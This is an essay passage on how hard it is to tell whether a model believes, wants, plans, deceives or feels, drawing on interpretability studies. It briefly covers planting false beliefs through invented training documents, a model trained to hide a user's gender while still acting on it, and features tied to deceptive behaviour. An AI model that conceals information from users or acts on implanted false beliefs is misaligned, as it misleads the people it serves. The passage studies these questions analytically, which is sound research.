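Finding out whether a model believes something or wants it is harder than finding out which subjects its internal states concern. If a probe shows that a household robot's internal states represent "door" and "shut", the robot may believe that the door is shut, want it shut, or be considering what would happen if it were. Believing that the door is shut should make the robot look for another way out, while wanting it shut should make the robot push it closed if somebody leaves it open. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have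 to find the internal states responsible for this difference in behaviour and alter them.

Shai and colleagues, whose work Goldstein and Levinstein describe, trained networks on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The geometry of the networks' internal activity matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the hidden states after seeing the sequence so far. Researchers already call such a set of probabilities a "belief state". The match shows that the networks carry the information a good believer would need, but not that they would use it to pursue a goal, as someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella to stay dry.

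Other researchers have tried to give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents that treat a false claim as true. They then test whether the model believes the claim. Smith and colleagues report that this training sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. Training alone therefore does not guarantee that the model holds the belief, and the researchers have to test it as they would any other model.

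A more promising variation tests whether the supposed belief affects what the model does. In one study that Smith and colleagues cite, the model learned that the user was of a particular gender and learned not to reveal this directly, but the information still affected its other behaviour. A person can likewise keep a belief secret but act on it, so this tests one ordinary implication of "believes" that asking the model would miss. It does not show whether the model would give up the belief given good evidence against it, or whether it was only playing a part.

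"Planning" has a similar mixture of implications. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku composes poetry. Goldstein and Levinstein report that internal features for possible rhyming words became active before the model wrote the line leading up to them. This is evidence that the model looks ahead, which is one thing "planning" implies. But poets who plan a rhyme usually also want the poem to be good, and may give up the rhyme if it spoils the sense. Early activity in a rhyming feature does not show that the model has that further aim.

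Readers can also mistake a feature's label for a description of the model's own state when it only describes the topic the model is processing. Researchers have found features associated with deceptive behaviour in another Claude model, and can use such features to steer what a model writes. But a feature might respond to any deception, including a con man's in a novel, and so be active when the model is deceiving nobody. Before treating the feature as evidence that the model intends to deceive, researchers would have to show that it was active when the model was trying to create a false belief and inactive when the model was reading about someone else doing so.

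This problem is hardest for emotion words. Anthropic's "functional emotions", which DeVita criticised, represent concepts of emotions. A model needs a concept of fear to write about a frightened child, but so does a novelist, who may be calm while writing. If researchers strengthened a state labelled "fear" and a chatbot became more cautious, they would have shown that the state affects caution, which is part of what we expect of fear.

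Researchers could also test whether the state responds to threats to the chatbot itself as well as to threats in stories, and whether it leads the chatbot to avoid those threats in several ways. Positive results would support more of the inferences people ordinarily draw when they call someone "afraid". But the chatbot might pass all these tests without feeling anything or having anything to lose.
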